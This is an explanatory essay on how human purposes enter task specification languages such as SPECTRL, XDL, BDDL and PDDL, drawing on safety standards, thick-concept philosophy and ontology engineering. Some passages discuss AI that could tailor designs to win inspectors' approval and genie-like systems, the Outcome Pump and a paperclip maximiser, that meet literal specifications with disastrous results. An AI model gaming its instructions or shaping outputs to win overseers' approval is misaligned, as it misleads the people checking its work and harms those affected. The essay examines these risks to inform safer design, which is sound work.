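# Human purposes in the vocabulary of task specification languages

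## What a task language is and how human purposes could enter it

A task specification language, or task language, is a restricted set of words or symbols, with rules for combining them, that people use to give tasks to a machine. Researchers have written task languages for household robots, automated chemistry laboratories and software agents that learn by trial and error. Some read like English with a small vocabulary, while others look more like algebra. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) calls the first kind a controlled natural language, meaning one that someone has deliberately constructed from a single natural language, that is more restrictive than its parent in words, grammar or meaning, and that speakers of the parent can still mostly understand.

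The parts of a task language are easier to see in the algebraic kind. Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring its behaviour, and a person usually has to write the scoring rule, called a reward function, by hand. This gets hard when a task has several objectives and some safety limits. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) offers a language for stating the objectives and limits as logical conditions, which a compiler turns into a reward function. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the same language, SPECTRL, and sets out its structure. S is the set of states the world can be in. A trajectory ζ = (s₀, s₁, …) is a sequence of states, and a specification φ is a function that assigns TRUE to every trajectory in which the machine accomplished the task and FALSE to every other. The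 user builds φ from atomic predicates, the basic vocabulary of the language. Each atomic predicate p comes with its own function f_p from S to {TRUE, FALSE}, so p is either true or false in every state. "And" and "or" join atomic predicates into longer conditions, and another rule lets the user require a condition b to hold in every state along the way.

That structure doesn't supply f_p. If the word is "door-open", somebody has to provide a test that takes a state of the world and returns whether the door is open. So the vocabulary of a task language includes both the basic words and whatever determines how the machine applies them, such as a sensor threshold, a table of values or a trained classifier. Much of the argument about human purposes concerns what must go into those tests.

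A task language can be portable without being free of human purposes. An instruction could apply in every kitchen, for example, and still be entirely about what people like to eat. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, designed a language with this kind of portability, so that a specification should not need rewriting when the machine moves to a different simulated world. They treat specifying behaviour as a kind of programming, with the environment as the input, the reward function as the program and the machine's resulting policy (its rule for choosing actions) as the output.

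In engineering, an ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a language or system treats as existing. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household chores, states its tasks in a logical language called BDDL and takes its object categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. BDDL's ontology therefore follows distinctions that English speakers already make. A world model, by contrast, is what a system uses internally to predict how its surroundings behave. It can be far richer than the task language's ontology. For example, a chemistry system may predict thousands of reactions that its users have no words for. A human model is the part of a system, if it has one, that represents or predicts what people think, prefer, approve of or do.

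### Systems that know a subject but not people

Some researchers would like to build capable systems that have no model of humans. A domain-restricted system works on one subject, such as chemistry, without knowledge of people or of itself. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, comes close. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes it as highly intelligent in one narrow domain but lacking autonomy and generality, and counts it as easy to control. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) discusses a much more ambitious version called "STEM AI", in which developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it is not thinking about anything else.

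The main attraction of a system without a detailed picture of human behaviour is that it is badly placed to trick anyone. Its work may also be easier to check. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of asking an AI system to design a city's mass transit. A design that looks good to the inspectors is better evidence of a good design if the system knows only about transit, because a system that knows what people tend to approve of may have fitted the design to their approval. Whether such benefits outweigh the costs is disputed, and Hubinger himself points out that a system that cannot think about people cannot help to align later AI systems with them. Building a broadly capable system without a human model would also take deliberate effort. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers often pretrain modern systems on web-scale datasets, which are full of people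 writing about themselves and one another.

A system that knows nothing about people still needs instructions from them. AlphaFold has a single job, which its builders chose in advance, but a system that could do almost any chemistry needs someone to tell it which chemistry to do. Engineers divide this work into specification, which defines the desired behaviour, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Users can give an ordinary chatbot vague instructions because it fills the gaps from what it has learned about people. A domain-restricted system lacks that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore require either people alone, or systems that do not model people, to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that are independent of humans. They list this among the difficulties of their own proposal, because explicit specifications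 tend to leave out things that people care about.

This difficulty arises in the task language, the only channel through which people's wishes are supposed to reach the system. If the language also conveys what those people are like, the restriction has partly failed.

### A language with three slots

An invented example keeps the discussion concrete. Suppose a chemistry system accepts sentences with exactly three slots: an action, an object and a condition. There are 8 actions (PURIFY, HEAT and DISSOLVE among them), 50 objects (tap-water, ethanol, table-salt and so on) and 6 conditions, including SAFE, USEFUL and COMPLETE. That gives 8 × 50 × 6 = 2,400 possible sentences. One of them is:

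PURIFY tap-water SAFE

The user means that the system should treat tap water until it is safe. To act on the sentence, the system needs a test for which liquids count as tap water, a way to tell what to remove, and a test for when to stop.

Chemists already have a working task language. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) describes XDL, the Chemical Description Language, which represents a synthesis as a sequence of steps. It reports 44 implemented top-level steps, such as "add", "separate" and "evaporate", with a vocabulary close to the one chemists use in published procedures. One example adds 125 mL of acetic acid to a reactor and heats the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. Software compiles the steps into commands for whatever robot is available, and a table of physical properties helps supply details missing from the written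 procedure, such as the temperature at which a solvent boils under reflux. The team automated the synthesis of 12 compounds this way, including the analgesic lidocaine.

The XDL code specifies how to make lidocaine, and it doesn't need to mention pain or the chemist's reason for wanting the drug. The three-slot language instead states the goal and leaves the procedure to the machine. The XDL approach keeps purposes out of individual sentences fairly well, but somebody must already know the procedure, and the strongest reason for building a powerful domain-restricted system is to do things that nobody yet knows how to do.

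Human purposes can enter PURIFY tap-water SAFE most obviously through the evaluative word SAFE. Water that is safe for an adult to drink may not be safe for an infant, for tropical fish or for a hospital drip, and no property of the water alone determines which of these the user had in mind. Similarly, "useful" leaves open to whom, and "complete" leaves open for what purpose. PURIFY also depends on a purpose, though less obviously. *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* (Hammer, Leonov and colleagues, 2021) describes every batch reaction as passing through the same stages of reaction, workup, isolation and purification. The product and the by-product are both just molecules, and the by-product counts as an impurity because a chemist wanted the product.

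Human purposes can also enter through ordinary categories, where they are harder to notice. "Tap-water", for example, has no chemical formula, and its composition varies from town to town. Samples belong to the category because a water supply delivered them to a tap for people to use. A category is value-laden if nobody could reliably draw its boundary without knowing what people want. Whether "tap-water" meets this test or is merely untidy is debatable. Real task languages contain many categories of this sort. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the household benchmark to 1,000 activities and drew its objects from 5,000 how-to articles, ending with 2,964 categories. Annotators and a language model recorded which states the objects in each category can be in. An apple, for example, can be cooked or sliced but not switched on. They also attached numbers to many pairs of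 category and state, such as the temperature at which an apple counts as cooked.

The last way human purposes can enter is through the choice of which tasks the language can state, even if every word is as neutral as "heat to 87 °C". Researchers selected the 100 activities in the original *BEHAVIOR*. For the larger version, Li and colleagues took about 2,000 candidates from time-use surveys and how-to articles and asked 1,461 people in the United States how much they would like a robot to do each one. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The final list consists of the 909 highest-scoring activities plus 91 from the earlier benchmark. Here the influence of human wishes is deliberate and documented, which is unusual. The designer of the three-slot language made the same sort of choice without a survey, by including tap water among the 50 objects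 and leaving out nearly all other chemical substances. Picking one of the language's 2,400 sentences takes only about 11 bits of information, but choosing which sentences it could contain probably took much more.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a task language "contains human values" could mean any of the following:

- People made the language to serve their own ends (the origin claim).
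- Nobody, human or machine, can apply its words correctly without knowing something about human ends (the application claim).
- A reader could infer human ends from the language (the inference claim).
- A system that uses the language must contain a human model (the containment claim).

For the cooked apple, some of these claims are true and others false. People wanted a word for cooked apples because they eat them, so the origin claim holds. The simulator applies the word by comparing a temperature with a stored number, which requires no notion of eating, although the annotator needed one to choose the number. The application claim is therefore true of the annotator and false of the program, and the containment claim is false. The inference claim seems fairly plausible, at least for the benchmark as a whole, because a patient reader of its tens of thousands of entries could probably work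 out that its makers heat many plants before eating them.

A designer might treat SAFE in the same way, replacing it with a table of limits on lead, bacteria and so on. The system would then contain the table but no human model, which is enough for the cases the table covers. The application claim leads to the containment claim only if no table that people could realistically write is good enough, because the system then has to work out for itself what would harm a drinker. Arguments that go straight from "the word is value-laden" to "the machine must model people" don't show that such a table is out of reach. A system can also have a human model that its task doesn't require, as when a system pretrained on the web is instructed only to heat a flask.

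The best-known statement of the worry is Kumar and Garrabrant's remark that tasks that seem unrelated to people still "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Read literally, this is the inference claim. One of their examples, that abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them, supports that claim. Their other example, designing a transit system, goes further. They think it is hard to specify this task without modelling people at all, because people will ride the system, and this is close to the containment claim. They don't measure how much information leaks, and "at least a little" could be too little to matter.

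Hardly anyone disputes the origin claim. The open question is whether a task language can be free of human purposes in any stronger sense, or whether every language that can state worthwhile tasks must include a compressed description of what people care about.

One answer is that human purposes enter through the evaluative words, because "safe", "useful" and "complete" have no content until someone defines them by what people care about. Many ontology engineers think that people build every inventory of concepts for some use and that its divisions reflect that use, while realists reply that a good inventory records divisions that exist regardless of its use. Critics in design studies focus more on the menu than on the words, and argue that a fixed list of options reflects its designers' priorities even if each option sounds neutral. Semantic externalists in the philosophy of language hold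 that a word's meaning depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, in which case PURIFY gets some of its meaning from the people who use it, whatever the machine has stored. By contrast, defenders of natural abstractions expect the structure of the world to lead many different learners, human or not, to the same categories, and think that people could state tasks in those categories. Some AI safety researchers also argue that a task can be both safe and worthwhile even if its statement contains no human values.

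## The view that "safe", "useful" and "complete" cannot be applied without knowing what people care about

A designer who wanted to take human purposes out of the three-slot language would probably start with SAFE, USEFUL and COMPLETE, and the obvious approach is to define each word by something a chemist can measure. People who think the words are value-laden expect this to fail, because any definition good enough to sort new cases correctly has to draw on what people care about. The AI safety writer Yudkowsky took this view furthest in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, concluding that no request to a sufficiently powerful machine is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. He used a story about a burning building, but the reasoning is easier to follow with the word "poison".

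### Poison, paperclips and hormones

Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons and carrots are not, but nobody could work this out by looking for a feature that the poisons share. One has to find out what each substance does inside a human body, and at what dose, since enough water or oxygen will also kill a person. This does not yet make the category value-laden. X is fatally poisonous to a person Y if giving X to Y causes Y to die, and an experiment can settle whether it does, even if the process leading to death is very complicated.

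The word "die" is difficult to apply without knowing what people care about. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys nearly all of the brain but spares the part that keeps the body breathing, so that a hospital can maintain the body indefinitely. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal. Both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body, and the argument is that people classify them differently because they care much more about brains than about kidneys. Someone forced to choose between the poisons would want a classification that helps them avoid the worse outcome.

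If a poison turns much of the victim's cerebral cortex to fluid, whether it is fatal depends on whether the victim still counts as a living person. More scans won't answer that unless people already agree on which facts about a brain matter. The American dispute over Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support, was partly about this. An accurate description of the world is therefore not enough to determine which poisons are fatal, which makes "fatal poison" a value-laden category, or what some writers on AI alignment call an unnatural one.

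The kidney comparison is weaker than it looks, because losing a brain changes almost everything an observer could predict about a person, such as whether she will speak or recognise her children, while losing one kidney changes rather little. Even an observer with no stake in the matter would therefore put the two poisons in different groups. Values seem indispensable only for the cases in between, and how much that matters depends on how often a machine will encounter them.

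A machine powerful enough to create borderline cases could encounter them constantly. People can easily tell what counts as a paperclip, because they use clips to hold paper together and can test any doubtful object on a few sheets. But suppose some programmers value paperclips for their own sake and want a machine to fill the universe with them. They show it many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples and glue sticks, and it learns to sort new objects as they would. Later it becomes able to make new kinds of objects, including clips the size of molecules. The programmers would have decided, after some agonising, that these were not real paperclips, but they never considered the possibility. Their training examples therefore contain nothing about size, and the machine fills the universe with molecular clips.

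Trying a molecular clip on paper would not have helped, because these programmers don't want clips for holding paper. The only remaining test is what they would have decided. Telling the machine to ask them replaces one specification problem with another, since somebody must now specify what counts as asking, who counts as the programmer and what counts as a yes.

A medical version is closer to tasks that people might really set. Someone asks an AI system to cure cancer without important side effects. If a treatment raises the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, that probably isn't important. If it raises serotonin by 5% and this noticeably changes the patient's mood, most people would say that it is. A system with flawless biology could predict both changes, including the change of mood. It could not deduce from the biology that moods matter more than hormone levels, because an agent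 could in principle care about any set of variables at all. The boundary around "important" may therefore take a long message to describe, even in a vocabulary that is very good for predicting human bodies. People tend to overlook this because they apply the word without effort. (One proposed way round the problem is to penalise side effects of every kind, which might take less describing than the bad ones do.)

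### Safe for whom, useful for what

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society".

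So a definition written by engineers, for engineers, ultimately depends on values. This is fairly good evidence for the value-laden view, since the drafters had no stake in the philosophical argument. The definition also shows that much of the concept is empirical. Scientists can estimate the probability that a given dose of lead will damage a child's health, but they can't determine from the chemistry how high a probability people should accept.

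The guide also does not specify who should decide what level of risk is tolerable. It lists several factors that can determine this level, including society's values, a balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness. It also recommends reviewing the level when new technology makes improvements affordable. By this definition, a town's water could stop being safe because filters had become cheaper, even if the water's composition stayed the same. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an IEC dictionary entry about systems for storing electrical energy, has a similar definition and adds that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

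*The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) describes two ways that officials set the acceptable level of risk. They either go by what the people at risk already seem to accept, or fix a level in advance, as they do in aviation, rail and medicine. Fixed levels seem to be used for risks that people undergo passively. Road traffic has traditionally been handled the first way, on the theory that drivers accept the risk by driving, but the chapter argues that road users are mostly passive victims too. This dispute is about responsibility, so better crash statistics would not settle it.

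Before anyone can set a level of safety, they also have to say what the thing should be safe against. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) uses bridges to show how open this question is. People hold engineers responsible if a bridge collapses. But people also dive from bridges, drop objects on the boats below and jump to their deaths, and engineers have not traditionally considered most of this their problem.

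Hansson also argues that safe design means more than minimising the calculated risk, because the calculation may be wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts find that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save, which is poor value, but Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway. Similarly, a water supply with a very low estimated risk based on a single test may deserve the word "safe" less than one with a slightly higher estimate based on thousands of tests. Someone therefore also has to decide how much ignorance to tolerate.

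Max Boholm, Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson studied everyday English and found that people frequently use "safe" in comparative form, which counts against treating it as an all-or-nothing concept, according to the abstract in barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015). A designer could use the comparative to avoid setting a tolerable level, as in PURIFY tap-water SAFER. But the system would then have no point at which to stop, and it could not compare a sample with less lead and more bacteria to one with more lead and fewer bacteria unless somebody had told it how to weigh the two harms.

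"Useful" is simpler, because usefulness is openly a relation between a thing and an aim. Until someone names the aim, there is no set of things to which the word applies. If USEFUL means useful for at least one purpose, nearly all of the language's 50 objects qualify, since somebody can find a use for almost anything. If it means useful for every purpose, nothing qualifies. "Useful for most purposes" requires a list of purposes, and any list worth having will consist largely of things that people want to do. Once someone has named the purpose, though, ordinary chemistry can settle whether an object is useful for it. For example, whether ethanol is useful for dissolving a particular resin doesn't depend on human values.

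"Complete" has some uses that need no purpose. A list of the prime numbers below 100 is either complete or not, whatever anyone wants it for. But no treatment removes every foreign molecule from water, so a chemist who calls purification complete means that too little remains to matter, and the amount that matters is different for a car radiator and a hospital drip. The problem gets worse with harder tasks, such as producing a complete simulation of a particular human brain. Brains are probably chaotic, so no simulation will match the original output for output, and "complete" can only mean close enough. A simulation that sometimes chooses a different word may be close enough, while one that becomes psychotic is not, and explaining why requires a view about which differences between two minds are important.

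### Thick concepts

Philosophers have argued about words like these for decades, mostly with examples from ethics. "Good" and "right" are thin concepts, because someone who calls an act right has said almost nothing about what it was like. "Cruel", "courageous" and "kind" are thick, because they both describe and evaluate. Scanlon quotes Bernard Williams, who introduced the terminology, as saying that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. Facts determine whether such a word applies, and when it does, somebody often has a reason to do something.

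"Safe" fits this view well. Niklas Möller's doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), treats risk and safety as thick concepts and argues that their descriptive and evaluative aspects must be understood together. A European research project on the philosophy of risk reached a similar view. Its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS says that risk and safety are more like moral concepts such as justice than natural ones such as water or the electron, but that they still have an objective side.

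John McDowell argued in 1981 that an outsider cannot always learn the description and ignore the evaluation, as would be possible if the two aspects were separable. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's thought experiment about Theo, an observer who resembles an extremely detached anthropologist. Theo watches a community that admires some virtue and sees which actions its members call by that virtue's name, but he doesn't try to understand why they admire those actions. If the word simply picked out a feature that exists independently of the community's concerns, Theo could in principle learn to predict how its members will apply the word to new actions. McDowell finds it implausible that he always could.

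McDowell thought an outsider could predict how a community uses its value words without sharing its values, but only by at least trying to make sense of them. People sometimes overstate this as the claim that only those who share the values can use the words. If McDowell is right, a system that extends SAFE to new cases needs some understanding of why people want safe water, which amounts to a human model, but it doesn't need to want people to be safe.

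R. M. Hare thought the argument very weak. He said that a hard-bitten person who has no esteem for kindness can still predict what other people will call kind. But Hare's observer predicts this by judging what others are likely to esteem, so he already has the understanding that Theo lacks. Blomberg accepts that Hare missed the point but still finds McDowell's argument weak, partly because it rests on a contestable intuition about what Theo could manage. Language models extend words like "kind" to new cases quite well, but this doesn't settle the question, because they learned from text in which people explain their concerns at length and so are not in Theo's position. A fairer test would use a system trained only on physical measurements and verdicts given without explanation.

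Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, concede more in their reply. They grant that nobody can determine what an interesting thick concept applies to without making evaluative judgements, but they deny that this makes description and evaluation inseparable. In their view, McDowell considered only analyses in which the description alone determines what the concept applies to and the evaluation is added on, as when an ethnic slur means "is a German" plus contempt.

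They propose two other patterns. In one, the description limits which properties count, and an evaluation selects among them. Calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good because of a property it has as a distribution. Egalitarians think that property is equality and their opponents think it is proportion to merit, but neither side can call an act of generosity "distributively just" without misusing the words. In the other, the description itself contains an evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm to oneself for the sake of goods greater than that harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because what they defended was worth dying for, whereas a man who dies refusing to hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. Telling these cases apart requires a view on what is worth dying for.

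"Safe" appears to combine the patterns, and writing out a definition shows which parts require evaluations. A sample of water is safe if, for every harm h on a list H, the probability that a member of group G suffers h from using the water in way U is no more than a limit t_h. This definition rules out some mistakes, such as calling water safe because it is cheap. Toxicologists can estimate the probabilities, but people have to choose the list, the group, the way of using the water and the limits.

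If Elstein and Hurka are right about words of this kind, a designer can collect people's evaluations, enter them as settings and leave the empirical work to the machine, but if McDowell and Möller are right, people's use of "safe" will eventually depart from any such settings. Even the reductive view doesn't guarantee manageable settings, because Elstein and Hurka allow that judgements about what is good might follow no set of general rules. In that case, nobody could finish writing H.

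Other philosophers doubt that the disentangling argument shows much about thick concepts in particular. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the commitments of anyone who holds that thick concepts are irreducible, but argues that the disentangling argument fails as a general case against reductive views. Roberts also reads McDowell's original remarks as being about evaluation of every kind. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that descriptions may fail to capture evaluative words for general reasons that aren't specific to evaluation. If so, a designer who fails to define SAFE in physical terms can't infer that values are the reason, since "tap-water" might be just as hard to define because it is untidy.

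### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's story about getting what one asked for, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until an outcome you have specified occurs. The Pump has no mind and can't take instructions in English. You hold up a photograph of your mother so that its scanners can identify her, and you make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. Then the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, far from the centre of the building.

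The Pump has an emergency regret button, and its settings make any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely. A future in which a flaming beam kills you before you can reach the button satisfies those settings, because you never press it.

If you forbid explosions, she could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each condition you add leaves other bad outcomes possible, so the list keeps growing. You want her alive, and preferably not badly burned or traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you'd rather avoid it, and you would probably not accept the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Nobody can foresee which of their values they will need to judge the device's method, so they would have to include them all.

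In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the story is about the goals a superintelligent machine would need. He does not mean that such a machine would be unable to predict human values. This separates his argument from McDowell's. A system could model humans very well, predict that you would be horrified by the explosion, and cause it anyway because you had asked only for distance. A better definition of "safe" in its world model would not help unless the system's goal used that definition.

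In the story, the Pump will reliably cause the gas main explosion only if its settings very strongly favour extreme distances. The Pump ends on an outcome with probability proportional to p × (1 − r), where p is the outcome's ordinary probability and r is the reset probability you give it. With a fair coin, a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as Yudkowsky says. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a firefighter would ordinarily carry your mother out with probability 1 in 10, and that an explosion would throw her out with probability 1 in a million. If your settings favour the explosion by a factor of 100 because it moves her further, the firefighter is still 1,000 times more likely, but if they favour it by a factor of a billion, the explosion is 10,000 times more likely.

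Yudkowsky doesn't dispute this. He exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and even his Pump breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable. His conclusion is about devices that can reach almost any outcome by almost any means. Weaker systems still need some guidance. Even a gentle Pump could produce the broken neck, because people do fall from the windows of burning buildings. But the user of a weak system only has to rule out the bad outcomes it could plausibly cause, and for many machines that list is short. A bench-top water purifier that can heat, filter and add chlorine might scald someone, leave too much chlorine in the water or spill its waste. A competent engineer could write down most of what matters without having to describe anything close to an entire human morality.

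Limiting what a machine can do removes some of the need to tell it what people care about. If a machine has no connection to the gas supply, nobody needs to tell it that explosions are bad. Similarly, the paperclip machine goes wrong only after it becomes able to make objects outside the range of its examples. So the value-laden view is strongest for systems that search widely for new methods. Unfortunately, designers of domain-restricted systems have the most reason to build systems of this kind.

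### Numbers in place of "safe"

ISO and IEC advise drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can and to state the objective instead. For example, they prefer "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". Replacing SAFE with a table of limits on lead, bacteria and so on follows the same advice. The machine then only has to measure and compare.

The limits don't come from chemistry. Billarand (2022), in slides on radiation protection, shows a scale of tolerable risk that came from the Health and Safety Executive in England in the 1980s. The World Health Organization's guidelines for water quality also cite the scale, which runs from a yearly probability of death of 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Risks in one band are tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public except in exceptional circumstances. The probability of death is the same for both groups, so no measurement could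 explain why the judgments differ.

Safety factors in engineering show the same division between choosing a number and using it. Engineers who design a bridge with a safety factor of 2 calculate that it will resist twice the greatest load they expect it to meet. Hansson explains that the margin covers unexpectedly heavy loads, unexpectedly poor materials, design mistakes and unknown ways of failing. Somebody chose 2 rather than 3 by weighing the cost of steel against the chance of being wrong, because physics alone doesn't determine the number. Once it is chosen, a program can check every beam against it without any information about why a collapse would matter to people.

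Replacing "safe" with numbers therefore moves the judgment about what people care about into the choice of limits. This helps with a domain-restricted system, because the machine can apply the table without the understanding of people that the committee needed to write it. The benefit lasts only while the machine stays within the situations the committee had in mind. A purifier that can invent new treatments might kill the bacteria with a new disinfectant and leave behind a toxic by-product that the table doesn't list.

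The committee could guard against this by listing the minerals the water may contain, with a permitted range for each, and banning everything else. This would exclude unknown poisons without naming them, but it would also reject a lot of harmless water. The rule would still cover only the water, so a system could meet every limit and flush the extracted lead into the river that supplies the next town, unless the committee had also set limits for the river.

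## The view that every engineered ontology is built for a use, and the realist reply

The committee could not have limited lead in the river with a table that only had rows for properties of the treated water. If a language's ontology contains only samples, substances and concentrations, nobody can use the language to mention a river, however carefully they choose the numbers. Many ontology engineers generalise from cases like this and think that an ontology's intended use shapes what it includes, even when none of its terms is evaluative, but realists disagree.

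### Two meanings of ontological commitment

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. In *Ontology*, Smith (2003) includes events and relations in that study as well as objects. In the 1940s W. V. Quine proposed a test for what must exist for a particular theory to be true. One rewrites the theory in logical notation, using phrases of the form "there is an x such that", and asks what the x's must include. "There is a prime number greater than a million" can be true only if there are numbers, so anyone who asserts it has an ontological commitment to numbers. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but not an additional thing called whiteness.

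Engineers use the term "ontology" differently. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as an explicit specification of a conceptualization, which is a simplified view of the world "that we wish to represent for some purpose". A program commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. This commitment is an agreement about usage, so two programs can share a vocabulary while knowing different things, and neither has to be able to answer every question the vocabulary can express.

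Gruber proposed five criteria for judging an ontology. Its definitions should be clear, its axioms should not imply anything that contradicts those definitions, and users should be able to add specialised terms without revising the existing ones. The other two criteria matter most for task languages. Minimal encoding bias means designers should not make choices merely to suit a notation or software. Minimal ontological commitment means the ontology should make as few claims about the world as its intended use allows.

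He illustrates encoding bias with three definitions of a physical quantity. The first defines a quantity as a pair of a number in a particular computer format and a unit from a fixed list of seven. The computer format has nothing to do with lengths or weights, and people who measure in feet can't use the fixed list. The second allows any real number and lets users define new units, but it implies that 6 feet and 2 yards are different quantities, because the pairs differ. The third makes the number depend on the unit requested, so one length can be both 6 in feet and 2 in yards.

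Designers can't tell which commitments are minimal until they know what the ontology is for, so aiming for minimal commitment doesn't make a vocabulary neutral. Gruber says that his criteria rest on the purpose of the ontology rather than on "a priori notions of naturalness or Truth". He still wants to keep purposes out of the definitions. A concept may owe its existence to a social situation, he writes, but its definition should not depend on that situation. He therefore accepts the origin claim but tries to avoid the application claim. This doesn't always work, because some basic terms, such as "unit of measure", have no complete formal definition and get their meaning from human interpretation.

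Realists can take some encouragement from the problem with 6 feet and 2 yards, though. Gruber rejected the second version of the definition because lengths exist in the world independently of how anyone measures them. So even an engineer who doesn't treat naturalness as a criterion corrected a definition by appealing to how things are.

### What a plumber, a toxicologist and a hydrologist need

In 1987 Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran described the "interaction problem", which is that the way people represent knowledge for solving a problem depends heavily on the problem and on the method of reasoning they plan to use. For example, a program that diagnoses lead contamination in drinking water could use the rule "if the first water of the morning is high in lead and later water is low, suspect the pipes in the house". A program that designs plumbing needs the rate at which water of a given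 acidity dissolves lead. The rule and the rate rest on the same chemistry, but a designer couldn't use the diagnostic rule to work out how much lead a new pipe would release.

Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox turned this dependence on use into a method in 1995. According to the University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology*, builders first describe scenarios in which people would need the ontology, then list the questions it must answer, known as competency questions. They define a terminology in first-order logic, restate the questions in those terms, and add the axioms that give the terms their meaning. The questions determine the ontology's scope. For example, "Which houses lose water if valve 12 closes?" requires houses, valves and some relation of supply. An ontology can fail this test even if all its axioms are true, because it may not cover what its users need to ask about.

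Three invented and deliberately narrow ontologies for tap water show how much this can exclude.

| | Plumber | Toxicologist | Hydrologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of thing | pipes, joints, valves, taps | substances, doses, people, organs | rain, rivers, aquifers, wells |
| Relations | connects to, is made of, leaks at | contains, swallows, damages | drains into, recharges, draws from |
| A request that fits | Stop the leak under the sink without cutting off the bathroom | Keep a child's daily intake of lead below a given dose | Pump the well without lowering the aquifer by more than a metre |
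| A request that does not fit | Keep lead out of a child's blood | Replace the pipe that the lead comes from | Shut off the water to one house |

Suppose acidic water from a well is dissolving lead from an old pipe, and a child is drinking it. The plumber can ask for the lead pipe to be replaced with a copper one, but the plumber's ontology can't express any reason to prefer copper. The toxicologist can ask for the child to swallow less lead, but a machine could comply by giving the child less to drink. The hydrologist can ask for water from another aquifer, but can't refer to that water once it enters the mains. None of these ontologies contains a falsehood or an evaluative word, and everything in them exists. Merging them would allow all six requests in the table, but not a request for water that tastes better.

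A concern with health is fairly plain in the toxicologist's ontology, but the hydrologist's could belong to someone who wants to irrigate a field, supply a town or understand an aquifer. The use-based view therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that some use shaped each ontology than to the claim that a reader could work out which use it was.

### A language meant to contain only "physics"

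People who run competitions between computer programs have a practical reason to want a neutral language, since any bias in it would favour some entrants. In *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) present the Planning Domain Definition Language, which they designed for a contest between planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They wanted PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. They left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals, and admitted that this gave the notation an "almost perverse aura of neutrality".

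Their briefcase example shows the difference. Moving a briefcase from home to the office has two effects: it is now at the office, and it is no longer at home. A user can label the first as the primary effect and the second as a side effect. The planner may then move the briefcase to get it to the office, but not merely to get it out of the house, even though the move still has both effects.

Even a tiny domain with no advice in it involves a lot of choices. This one describes blocks on a table:

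```
(define (domain blocks)
  (:requirements :strips :equality)
  (:predicates (on ?x ?y) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  (:action stack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x)
                       (clear ?y) (not (= ?x ?y)))
    :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (not (on-table ?x))
                 (not (clear ?y))))
  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
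    :effect (and (on-table ?x) (not (on ?x ?y))
                 (clear ?y))))
```

The first action puts a block from the table onto another block, and the second puts it back on the table. "Clear" means that nothing is on top. If blocks A and B both start clear on the table, and the goal is (on A B), the planner returns a single step, (stack A B).

With three blocks, the domain distinguishes exactly 13 states: six towers of three, six arrangements with a stacked pair and a single block, and one with all three on the table. A goal can only sort those states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It cannot require two blocks to stand side by side, or the red one to be on top. The table always has room for another block. The domain omits mass, which a physicist might have begun with, but includes "clear" because it matters to anything that lifts one block at a time from above.

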